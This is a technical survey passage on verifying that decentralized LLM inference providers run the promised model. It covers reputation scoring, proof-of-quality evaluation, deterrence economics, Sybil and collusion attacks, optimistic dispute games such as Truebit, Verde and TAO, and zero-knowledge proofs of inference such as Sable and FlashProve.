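Penalties are stronger than rewards. The committee counts how many of the last five epochs had an abnormally low average. If that count, $c$, is at least two, the weight on the new score falls from 0.6 to $6/(7+5c)$ at the strictest setting.

Suppose a server normally scores 0.6 but scores 0.3 in two consecutive epochs. Its reputation falls from 0.60 to 0.42 and then to 0.27. Fang and colleagues treat any server below 0.4 as untrusted. Even if the server's scores return to normal immediately, its reputation stays below 0.35 for three more epochs because the two low scores still count.

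A test of the method used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B as the promised model and ran for 35 epochs of 50 prompts each. The dishonest servers ran Llama models with one or three billion parameters, or ran the right model but altered the prompts. Single answers could be misleading, but the averages separated the smaller models from the honest server after the first epoch. With the mildest penalty, the dishonest servers' reputations settled between 0.2 and 0.4. With the strictest penalty, most fell below 0.1 within five epochs.

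These were easy cases because the substitutes were much smaller and the servers used them for every answer. If honest answers average 0.6 and substituted ones 0.3, a server that substitutes a tenth of its answers averages 0.57, well above the cut-off. Predictable text also scores higher, so a small model that writes bland or repetitive answers could beat an honest server that samples its words at random. The surprisal test in *API-TAIL* corrects for this.

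Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish two models with statistically similar outputs. They describe it as a check that a server behaves as expected, not as proof of which model it runs.

The checks take little compute. Fang and colleagues plan for 50 tests per server per day, and one A100 GPU can score about 21 answers a minute, enough for almost 600 servers. The total compute is higher because every committee member repeats the scoring. If one server handled all the requests in the running example, 50 tests a day would amount to about 0.15% of its answers.

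### Scoring quality instead of checking the model

Some networks pay providers for the quality of their answers, a method known as Proof of Quality. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which several evaluator nodes each score an answer from 0 to 10. The network combines the scores into a consensus that determines the provider's pay. Evaluators earn more when their scores are closer to the consensus.

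A dishonest evaluator can raise a friend's pay by giving high scores. Suppose three honest evaluators give 6, 6 and 7, and two dishonest ones each give 10. The average is 7.8 but the median is 7. In simulations based on real evaluator scores, medians and averages that leave out the extremes resisted manipulation better than a simple average.

Tian and colleagues also give each evaluator a trust weight, which acts as its reputation. The weight rises if the evaluator's score is within five points of the consensus and falls if it is further away. This threshold is lenient on a ten-point scale. An evaluator that always scores three points too high gains weight more slowly than an accurate one, but both eventually reach the maximum.

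The scores may also be poor measures of quality. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared automatic scores with a reference measure of quality for 2,000 answers in *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference*. The best single scoring method had a correlation of 0.75 with the reference, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was −0.44 for a measure of how well the answer matched the question and −0.38 for agreement among evaluators. Both methods therefore tended to give better answers lower scores, although they had weak positive correlations on summarization tasks alone. A combined score that included them had a correlation of only 0.51, which rose to 0.76 when they were removed.

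Even a perfect quality score would not identify the model. The 8B Llama can answer many easy questions as well as the 70B, so a provider could send only those questions to the smaller model and keep its high score. The reward formula in Tian and colleagues' design also favours faster models when quality is equal. This is reasonable for a buyer who only wants useful answers, but it doesn't help one who chose a particular model because it had passed a safety test, or a researcher publishing results about that model. Code with a hidden security hole might also get a high score.

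### When the loss of future business deters cheating

Reputation can deter a provider from cheating only if the provider expects to earn money from its good name. Suppose an honest provider earns a margin $m$ in each period, such as a month. Cheating in one period earns it an additional $g$, but with probability $p$ the network detects the cheating and permanently excludes the provider. The discount factor $D$, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period.

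If the provider stays honest, its future income after the current period is worth

$$Dm + D^2m + D^3m + \dots = \frac{Dm}{1-D}.$$

By cheating once, it gains $g$ but loses this future income with probability $p$. Cheating fails to pay if

$$g \le \frac{mDp}{1-D}.$$

The same condition applies to a provider that cheats in every period until the network catches it. With $D$ = 0.99 and $p$ = 0.05, the limit is about $5m$, so the threat of exclusion deters any cheat worth less than about five months' margin.

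Suppose the provider in the running example keeps a fifth of its revenue, or 276 dollars a month, as profit. Serving the 8B model to everyone would earn it another 1,250 dollars a month. With $D$ = 0.99, a 4.6% chance of detection per month is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Checking one random answer in a hundred would expose the provider within a day.

A saboteur is harder to deter. The provider's future business is worth about 27,300 dollars today. If the network checks 1% of answers, a provider that corrupts a single answer has an expected loss of only 273 dollars, which a bribe of 10,000 dollars would more than cover.

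The result depends heavily on $D$, which also reflects how likely the business is to survive. If a provider expects a 10% chance each month of losing its customers for other reasons, $D$ is at most 0.9. With $p$ = 0.05, the limit then falls from about five months' margin to less than half a month's.

### The cost of cheap new names

Exclusion is no threat if a provider can return under a new name, at no cost, and get all its business back at once. It then loses nothing when the network catches it, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile. If starting again costs the provider an amount $L$, the condition becomes

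$$g \le pDL.$$

Suppose a new provider must wait 100 periods before it earns any margin. With $D$ = 0.99, the wait costs about $63m$, and with $p$ = 0.05 it deters cheating that gains up to $3.1m$. A wait of ten periods deters cheating only when the gain is less than $0.5m$. Honest new providers also bear the cost of waiting.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied whether a community can avoid this problem. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and newcomers replace some of the players in each period. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one exploits a cooperative partner, the exploiter gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both try to exploit each other, neither gets anything.

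If nobody can change names, players can sustain almost complete cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if changing names is free, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating after any cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more stable solution is for newcomers to cooperate while established players exploit them at least some of the time. If a tenth of the players are new in each period, the average payoff is about 0.95 points instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Some mistreatment of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can freely take new names.

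An inference network could impose dues on newcomers through lower pay, fewer customers or more checks. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a waiting period in a system where many owners' machines train a model together. New identities must wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the training or take part in the most important votes. Rules like this make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones.

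An entry fee lets a network trust newcomers immediately. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee may keep poorer participants out and still be too low to stop the richest ones from cheating repeatedly. An honest provider gets a deposit back when it leaves, but it can't use the money until then, and somebody must have the authority to decide when a provider forfeits it.

### Many names with one owner

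A provider can also use many names at the same time. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this tactic its usual name. A network that asks several apparently separate providers to repeat a task may be asking the same party each time. In Sarmenta's system, five newcomers who agree can get a result accepted at the 99.9% threshold, even if all five belong to the same saboteur.

Douceur considered whether a network could expose false identities by making each one prove that it has its own computer, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest computer that the network wants to admit, so a party with a hundred times that computing power can pass as a hundred participants. If the network tests identities at different times, a single computer can pass any number of tests. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't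 solve the problem, because once a party has enough false identities, they can vouch for more.

Douceur concludes that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Some networks rely on an authority implicitly, for example by using internet addresses or keys built into hardware. These can limit the number of identities, but the network then depends on whoever issues the addresses or keys. In an inference market, one company may also own thousands of real GPUs. A test of computing power would count them correctly but would not reveal that they have the same owner.

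Fang and colleagues require their verifiers to have real-world identities and assume that attackers control less than a third of them. This makes false identities harder to create but limits who can become a verifier. Friedman and Resnick propose a more private solution, in which an intermediary issues each person only one pseudonym per community. The person sends the pseudonym in disguised form, and the intermediary checks their real identity and signs the pseudonym without seeing it. Other members can verify the signature but can't learn who the person is. They still have to trust the intermediary to check identities properly, and a company might get several pseudonyms by registering several subsidiaries.

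Giving newcomers little influence also reduces the damage from false identities. Jia and colleagues tested their system against an attack by 300 of them. It made the right decision about 84% of the time when reputation determined voting power, compared with 48% when stake size did. They tested votes on updates to a shared model, so the figures may not apply to inference.

### Ratings from friends

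A group of providers can improve their scores by giving each other good ratings. Honest customers may also give misleading ratings. Friedman and Resnick report that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared negative feedback in return.

A network can stop providers from choosing their own reviewers by counting only checks it assigns at random. It then has to pay for those checks, and colluders can still end up checking each other.

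Networks can also try to detect collusion, and Staab proposes an algorithm for this in a thesis on choosing trustworthy sources. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to find nodes whose votes are suspiciously similar, and lower their reputations. The test flags a pair if such a close match would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. A network of 1,000 nodes has almost 500,000 pairs, so testing them all would flag about 5,000 honest pairs. Honest evaluators also have good reason to agree, since they are judging the same work.

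### Good conduct until one large prize

A provider may behave well for years and then use its reputation to commit one profitable fraud. The risk is greatest when it plans to leave the market, because it no longer has future income to lose. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which owners can sell their names privately when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations until then. But customers may then be trusting a record that somebody else earned.

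A network can require a deposit that matches the value of the work, or limit the value of the jobs it gives to any one provider. Honest providers can lose more to false alarms when deposits are large, and job limits keep the network from fully using its most reliable providers.

A network can also set a minimum check rate for everyone, however good their record. Suppose it checks 10% of newcomers' answers and 1% of proven providers' answers, and proven providers produce 90% of the answers. It then checks 1.9% of all answers, less than a fifth of the 10% it would check if it treated everyone as a newcomer. Reducing the rate for proven providers to zero would save only another 0.9 percentage points. It would also make $p$ zero for those providers, and with no chance of detection, even the most valuable reputation would give them no financial reason to stay honest.

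## Optimistic verification: accepting results unless someone disputes them

Optimistic verification lets anyone who doubts a result trigger a check, whereas with random checks and reputation scores the network chooses which results to examine. The network accepts every result provisionally, and challengers have a fixed time, the dispute window, to object. If nobody objects, the result becomes final. Otherwise, a referee decides who is right, and the loser usually forfeits a deposit.

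The referee often has much less computing power than the provider. It may be a customer's laptop or a blockchain, and neither can run a 70B model. These systems therefore need a way to settle a dispute about a long computation without repeating all of it.

### Finding the first disputed step

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes refereed delegation, a method for ordinary programs. A client with little computing power gives the same task to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

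Suppose two servers run the same program from the same starting state, where a state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment. If their final states differ, there must be a step where both servers started in the same state but ended in different ones. The referee only has to find that step and run it.

After every step, each server commits to its state with a hash. The referee compares the hashes halfway through the program. If they match, it searches the second half, and if they differ, it searches the first. This halving is called bisection. The table shows the search through a program of 1,024 steps when the servers first disagree at step 700.

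| Round | Compare states after step | Result | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Same | 513 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Different | 513 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Same | 641 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Different | 641 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Same | 673 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Same | 689 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Same | 697 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Different | 697 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | Same | 699 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

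The referee then runs step 700 from the state that both servers accept and sees which server got it right. A program twice as long needs only one more round, so a million steps take 20 rounds. If the hashes are roots of Merkle trees, the servers can open just the parts of memory that the disputed step uses.

A dishonest server can't win the dispute by lying about its earlier states. If it copies the honest server's hashes for a while, the disputed step is the one where it stops copying. The honest server computed that step correctly from a state both servers accept, so it wins.

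The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a prototype that applies the method to ordinary Windows programs, and reports tests on commercial cloud servers. The guarantee fails if every server is dishonest, and no dispute arises if they all return the same false answer.

### Truebit: a blockchain as referee

Every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats the same calculations, so only small calculations are practical. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gets around this limit with Truebit, a system that uses refereed delegation. A solver posts an answer and a deposit on the Ethereum blockchain, and anyone who also posts a deposit can challenge the answer. Ethereum's computers settle the dispute, and a party that misses a deadline loses.

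Messages on a blockchain are slow, so the solver posts several hashes per round. With $c$ hashes per round, searching a program of $t$ steps takes $\log t / \log c$ rounds. At $c$ = 32, searching 1,024 steps takes two rounds instead of ten.

Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to assume that one honest party would always check, because few people would keep checking without pay. They dealt with this verifier's dilemma by planting errors. In about one task in 1,000, the solver has to post a wrong answer, and checkers who report it share a jackpot. A tax on customers funds the jackpot. They estimated this tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of each task, or 0.7 to 7 cents on a request that sells for 0.14 cents in the running example.

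Checkers may still be tempted to skip the work, according to *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018). The paper proposes assigning each task to several solvers, who must all submit an answer, and holding a dispute if their answers differ.

Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that process transactions outside the main blockchain, use similar dispute games. Allen and colleagues explain that these networks' software imitates an ordinary processor and updates a Merkle tree every time a program writes to memory. This is too slow for neural networks, which write huge numbers of values and depend on GPUs to compute them in parallel.

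### Verde: from one step to one operator

Disputes over neural networks can use larger steps than single processor instructions. *Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates this with a four-layer model, $f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(x))))$, where the referee looks for the first layer whose output is in dispute. Seven rounds would be enough to find that layer among the 80 in the 70B Llama. But the layer would still contain almost 900 million weights, so a weak referee needs to narrow the dispute further.

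Verde, the system for which Arun and colleagues built RepOps, does this in two phases. The first finds the training or inference step at which the providers' records diverge. The second looks inside that step at the computation graph, which lists the model's operators, such as matrix multiplications, and the connections between them. For each operator, a provider records its type, its connections and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operator for which the two records differ and decides the dispute according to the difference:

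- If the operator or its connections differ, the referee looks up the correct ones in the model's published graph.
- If an input differs, the provider must prove where it came from. For a weight, this takes a Merkle proof that it belongs to the agreed model. For the output of an earlier operator, the referee consults that operator's record, which both providers accept.
- If only the output differs, the referee runs the operator.

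A provider that honestly recorded using the 8B model would lose at the first comparison, and one that honestly recorded using 4-bit weights would lose at the second. If either falsified its records to look like the 70B model's, some operator's recorded output would not follow from its inputs, and the referee would find the error by running that operator.

The referee needs only about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The providers need much more, because at least two of them have to do the whole task. RepOps roughly doubles the resources needed for each run of the 8B Llama, so two providers together use about four times as much as one ordinary 32-bit run.

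Verde requires bitwise equality, so it needs RepOps. Without RepOps, the referee would rule against any honest provider whose rounding differed from its own. RepOps is restricted to a single GPU, so Verde is too. Arun and colleagues also leave a blockchain referee to future work, partly because Ethereum has no built-in support for fractional arithmetic.

A referee with its own GPUs may not need bisection to find a disputed step. Alves and colleagues have a committee re-run the whole request and compare the bytes, which takes less than a second of machine time in the H100 example. Bisection is more useful when the referee can't run the model or when the task is as long as a training run. Alves and colleagues say one honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but the committee decides whether to convict. The provider's answer stands only if two thirds of the committee vote for it, so slightly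 more than a third could convict an honest provider.

### TAO: disputes with a tolerance for rounding

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, let providers keep their normal GPU software and allow each operator's output to vary within a tolerance. They use two kinds of tolerance. The first is a theoretical bound, which follows from the rules of computer arithmetic. If a GPU adds $n$ numbers one after another, the difference between its result $\hat{s}$ and the exact sum $s$ is at most

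$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006, for 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 numbers, the bound is about 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. Rounding errors rarely all go in the same direction, so Yao and colleagues use a probabilistic bound that grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. It is about 16 times smaller in this example and holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if the errors are independent.

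The second kind of tolerance comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of Nvidia GPU, and compared every operator's outputs between each pair of GPUs. They recorded the differences at percentiles from typical to extreme, took the largest value at each percentile, and multiplied it by three for safety. In the language models they tested, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

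A dispute goes as follows:

1. Before the service starts, the model's owner publishes the tolerances and the Merkle roots of the weights and the computation graph.
2. The provider runs a request and posts a commitment to the input, the output and its settings.
3. A challenger re-runs the request and opens a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the measured tolerance.
4. The provider divides the graph into consecutive parts and commits to the values that enter and leave each one. The challenger re-runs the parts and chooses the first whose output is out of tolerance. They repeat this until one operator remains.
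5. If the provider's output for that operator breaks the theoretical bound, the provider loses. If it is within the bound, a committee runs the operator and votes on whether the output is within the measured tolerance.

The committee needs an honest majority, but its members need much less computing power than the challenger.

Yao and colleagues tested two image models (ResNet-152 and Stable Diffusion v1-5) and two text models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B), all in 32-bit arithmetic. The models' graphs had 1,000 to 5,000 operators. The required software settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. A dispute over one pass through Qwen3-8B took 13 rounds when the provider divided the graph in two each time. The challenger had to do 0.46 to 1 times as much computation as the pass itself, and the range across all four models was 0.39 to 1.24. With BERT-large, dividing the graph into 12 parts instead of two reduced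 the number of rounds from 11 to about three.

A dispute used about two million gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Posting a result used about 226,000 gas even if nobody disputed it, more than ten times as much as a simple transfer of money. A provider could spread this cost over many answers by posting a single Merkle root for all of them.

### How much a provider can hide within the tolerance

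To test TAO's security, Yao and colleagues simulated a provider that adds small errors throughout the model to change its prediction while keeping every operator within its tolerance. With the measured tolerances, none of the attacks on the three models succeeded, even when the researchers tripled the tolerances. With the probabilistic bounds alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded, which is why TAO also needs the committee.

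These attacks failed, but they had difficult targets. On Qwen3-8B, the token the attacker wanted typically started about 18 or more logits behind the model's first choice. The attacks narrowed this gap by about 0.8 logits with the normal tolerances and by about 2 with the widest ones. A shift of 2 logits is enough to move a token into first place when it is only a seventh as likely as the leading one. A saboteur could therefore probably change a word where the model has two plausible choices, such as "approve" and "reject", while staying within the tolerance at every operator.

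Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a rule for choosing between near-ties, so that all honest machines pick the same token. But the rule needs a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie, and two honest machines may round to different sides of it. Their tests covered single passes through the language models. For a complete answer, they propose searching first for the disputed token and then for the disputed operator.

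The system produced no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.3%. A new type of GPU or a software update could raise that rate, because honest differences might then exceed the published tolerances. Yao and colleagues recommend approving hardware and software configurations in advance and recalibrating for each new one. Like other forms of re-execution, TAO works only for challengers who have the model's weights.

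### Somebody has to recompute the answer

The low overheads reported for these systems exclude the work of looking for fraud. A challenger has to recompute an answer to know that it is wrong, so a watcher that repeats every answer in full doubles the total computation.

Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits that users pay for, and give a total rate of 5% as an example. A false answer is then about as likely to escape detection as under ordinary spot-checks at the same rate.

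Optimistic verification has one advantage over random checks, which is that the people with the most to lose can choose what to recheck. A customer about to send $10,000 on a model's advice can easily justify rerunning a request that costs less than a cent. This gives some protection against a saboteur if the customer reruns the request before the dispute window closes.

The challenger also needs the prompt, the settings and the provider's output. If the provider posts a hash but withholds the data, nobody can show that the answer is false. If a challenger complains that it never received the data, a referee can't tell whether the challenger or the provider is lying unless the data went through a third party. Alves and colleagues require providers to publish an encrypted copy of each request and answer to a separate storage network.

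The text of the running example's million requests is easy to store, at about 8 gigabytes, but harder to keep private. *OVIG* (2026), which applies optimistic verification to training, requires providers to keep their evidence available and offers no privacy during disputes. Bisection can limit what the public sees to the disputed values, but the challenger still needs the whole prompt to recompute the answer. In Alves and colleagues' system, verifiers decrypt and re-run requests inside secure hardware, so customers have to trust that hardware.

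### How long a result stays provisional

Dispute windows typically last seven days, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025). At that length, about 233,000 of the running example's answers would be provisional at any time. A shorter window gives challengers less time to obtain the records, re-run the request and submit an objection, especially if the blockchain is congested.

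A dispute can add to the delay. If each side has an hour to respond in each of 13 rounds, a party that wants to stall can make the dispute last 26 hours. Teutsch and Reitwießner describe how someone could profit from stalling. Suppose a payout of 1,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) depends on an answer, but the solver deposits only 10 ether. The person who expects to lose the payout could become the solver and give a false answer just to delay it. To prevent this, the deposit has to reflect the value of whatever depends on the answer.

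Chan and colleagues propose letting customers rely on an answer immediately if the chip that produced it supplies a valid attestation, while keeping the dispute window open in case the chip is compromised. They estimate from simulations that this would cost an extra 7 cents per query, about 50 times the price of a request in the running example.

### A chat reply, a payment and an evaluation

People usually read and act on a chat reply within seconds. If a challenger wins a dispute days later, the reader may get a refund and the provider may lose its deposit, but neither undoes a decision the reader has already made. Few readers would pay to recheck a reply that costs a fraction of a cent, so the guarantee depends on watchers or random audits, which need access to private conversations. For most chat services, ordinary spot-checks with a deposit would deter cheating about as well as optimistic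 verification and be simpler to run.

The dispute window matters most when an AI agent makes a payment it can't reverse. Alves and colleagues consider verification especially valuable for agents that trade or manage funds, but a trading agent can't wait a week for each decision. If the provider's deposit is larger than the payment and goes to the victim of a wrong result, the agent can act at once. Otherwise, it could have two or three independent providers compute the answer before it pays, and call on a referee only if they disagree. Canetti and colleagues originally proposed this arrangement, which doesn't need a dispute window. A window is more practical for payments that can wait, such as insurance claims, but these are exposed to the delaying tactic Teutsch and Reitwießner describe.

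Optimistic verification is best suited to published evaluations, such as a developer's report of how its model performed on a safety test. Readers can wait weeks for a result to become final, and the developer can correct it later. Competitors and outside researchers have their own reasons to recompute it. The main difficulty is keeping the evidence usable, because someone may challenge the result a year later and would need the weights, prompts, random seeds and exact software versions, along with either a GPU that reproduces the original rounding or a calibrated tolerance for rounding differences. If the developer keeps the test questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them, only the few auditors who have seen them can bring a challenge.

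## Cryptographic proofs of a whole inference

Nearly every check on a single answer described so far needs someone with the model's weights to repeat the work. With a cryptographic proof, the provider instead runs a long extra computation and attaches the proof to the answer as a file. Anyone can check it later on an ordinary computer, without the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the claim being proved as $y = F(W, x, r)$, where $y$ is the answer, $W$ the weights behind a published commitment, $x$ the prompt and $r$ a random seed that the provider did not choose.

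Such a proof is usually called a zkSNARK, and it has four properties. An honest provider can always produce a proof that passes (completeness). A false claim passes only with a tiny probability (soundness). The proof is short, and checking it takes much less work than running the model (succinctness). It reveals nothing about the weights (zero knowledge), so the maker of a closed model can prove its answers to customers without releasing the model. Some of the systems below lack one of these properties.

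### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of a transformer's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplication, and a buyer can check a matrix product with much less work than it takes to compute one. The method is called Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the provider claims that $AB = C$, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

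The buyer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, multiplies the first row of $A$ by 1 and the second by 2, and adds them to get (7, 10). Multiplying this row by $B$ gives (105, 122). Combining the rows of $C$ in the same way also gives (105, 122), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in $C$, the rows of $C$ would have combined to (105, 124), and the claim would have failed.

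A false product can pass the check by luck. If the provider changes 22 to 24 and 50 to 49, the buyer still gets 122 because the second random number happens to be exactly twice the first, so the two errors cancel. If the buyer draws each random number from $p$ possible values after the provider has fixed $C$, this has a $1/p$ chance of happening. Sable uses a $p$ of about 2.1 billion.

In this small example, the check takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes only eight. For two $n \times n$ matrices, however, the standard method takes $n^3$ multiplications to compute the product, while the check takes $3n^2$. At $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 69 billion multiplications compared with 50 million.

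### Turning a model into equations

The check needs exact arithmetic, because a rounding difference would look like a false claim. Proof systems therefore replace the model's floating-point numbers with integers and calculate modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. The integers from 0 to $p-1$ form a finite field under this arithmetic.

A provider can exploit a check that compares only remainders. For example, 3 × 4 equals 5 modulo 7, so a provider could claim that 3 × 4 is 5 and pass. This is a practical risk for language models, because a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of Sable's prime. Solberg bounds both sides of every equation so that neither can grow large enough to wrap around.

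With the model in this form, a provider typically goes through these steps:

1. Once per model, it encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, such as the root of a Merkle tree.
2. For each request, it runs the integer model, records the intermediate values and commits to the record, called the trace.
3. It proves that the matrix products in the trace are correct, using a method called sumcheck.
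4. It proves the remaining steps, such as softmax, with lookup tables.
5. It opens the commitments at random points to show that the numbers in these proofs came from the committed weights and trace.

Sable's trace for a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model has about 600 billion numbers. These don't fit in the GPU's memory, so the prover works through the model one layer at a time.

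With the Fiat–Shamir method, the buyer doesn't have to be online to supply random numbers. The provider instead computes each number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't know the number before committing.

### How sumcheck works

Freivalds' algorithm requires the buyer to read all of $A$, $B$ and $C$, one of which may contain secret weights. With sumcheck, the buyer doesn't have to read them. The first number in the example is 7 × 5 + 10 × 7 = 105, and the provider wants to prove this sum to a buyer who has only commitments to the lists (7, 10) and (5, 7).

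The provider draws a line through each list. The line $a(t) = 7 + 3t$ gives 7 at $t = 0$ and 10 at $t = 1$, and $b(t) = 5 + 2t$ gives 5 and 7. Their product is

$$g(t) = (7 + 3t)(5 + 2t) = 35 + 29t + 6t^2.$$

The provider sends the three coefficients. The buyer checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 35 + 70 = 105$, then picks a random $t$, say 4, and computes $g(4) = 247$. The provider then opens its commitments to show that $a(4) = 19$ and $b(4) = 13$, and the buyer confirms that 19 × 13 = 247.

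If the provider claims a sum of 106, it must send a different polynomial to pass the first check. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two values of $t$, so the final comparison detects the false claim unless the random $t$ is one of them.

Longer lists take more rounds, 12 for lists of 4,096 numbers, because each round halves the lists. At the end, the buyer still needs only one value from each list. A single sumcheck can cover a whole matrix product if the product's entries are first combined at random, much as in Freivalds' algorithm. Because a proof contains a huge number of these checks, Sable draws the random values from a much larger field than the one it calculates in. Solberg puts the probability that a false claim survives the interactive form of the proof at $2^{-103}$.

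### Lookup tables for the other steps

Some steps of a transformer are not sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials and a division to turn attention scores into shares that add up to 1. For such functions, the two sides agree on a table that lists each input with its correct output, and the provider proves that every input–output pair in its trace appears in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries each, and Wang measured no loss in the models' ability to predict text, within the test's precision.

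One efficient method, LogUp, first combines each pair into a single number. Let $a_i$ be the numbers in the trace, $t_j$ those in the table, and $m_j$ the number of times the trace uses entry $j$. The provider shows that, at a random $X$,

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X - t_j}.$$

If the table contains 3, 4 and 5 and the trace contains 3, 3 and 5, the counts 2, 0 and 1 make the two sides equal. If the trace contains a 6, the left side has a term that no counts can reproduce on the right.

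Working modulo $p$ creates a loophole here too. If the trace contains the same false number $p$ times, its terms add up to zero. Sable's proof for 16,384 tokens makes 720 billion lookups, hundreds of times its prime, so Solberg splits them into 726 chunks, each too small for this to happen.

### How far the cost has fallen

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved a pass over 2,048 tokens through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. According to Solberg, committing to the weights took 986 seconds, and the proof then took 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

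Some later systems concentrated on smaller models. NanoZK proves a model layer by layer and links the proofs through a chain of hashes, so each layer has to start from the values the previous one produced. The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, and different machines can work on different layers. On one Intel Xeon processor, Wang measured 94 seconds for a single block of a model with 128 numbers per token. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, uses 768. For that size, Wang projected, but did not measure, about 68 seconds per block on a GPU, or 14 minutes for all 12 blocks.

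*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of an answer, whereas some earlier work covered only one token or one component of the model. It proves that the finished sequence is correct instead of encoding the whole generation process. The system handled about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and 1,855 a minute when several machines shared the work. Verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds.

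A system called VerInf produced the first proof for a model of commercial size. It proved 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that proving took 14.3 hours and the proof was 93.6 gigabytes. Checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores, so the proof was not succinct in any sense useful to a customer.

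The table compares systems for large models. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so the last column counts only active parameters.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per token and active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 seconds | 30 |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | DGX Spark | 1,000 | 14.3 hours | About 3,200 |
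| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | H100 and 24 processor cores | 24 × 1,024 | 223 seconds | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 0.69 |

By this measure, proving time has fallen about fiftyfold since zkLLM, though newer GPUs account for some of that. Sable's GPU, for example, has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100.

Proofs are still expensive for ordinary traffic. Solberg puts the GPU rental for a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text, a proof for one request in the running example would cost about 7 cents, roughly 50 times what the buyer pays for the answer.

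### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released the code for anyone to use. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick with weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits.

In Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks one for each token. FlashProve proves only the chosen experts' work and checks that the router chose correctly, without revealing its choice. It keeps about 232 gigabytes of weights in ordinary memory and loads them onto the GPU piece by piece, so one 80-gigabyte GPU is enough.

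The provider first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights. It has to make a new commitment after at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests at 24 per batch. Each customer downloads about 6.5 megabytes once, and then one proof per request.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 with 24 processor cores, and that a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes. A customer can check that proof in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. If a provider attached such a proof to each of a customer's million requests a month, the customer would receive almost 19 terabytes of proofs and need about eight processor threads running all month to check them.

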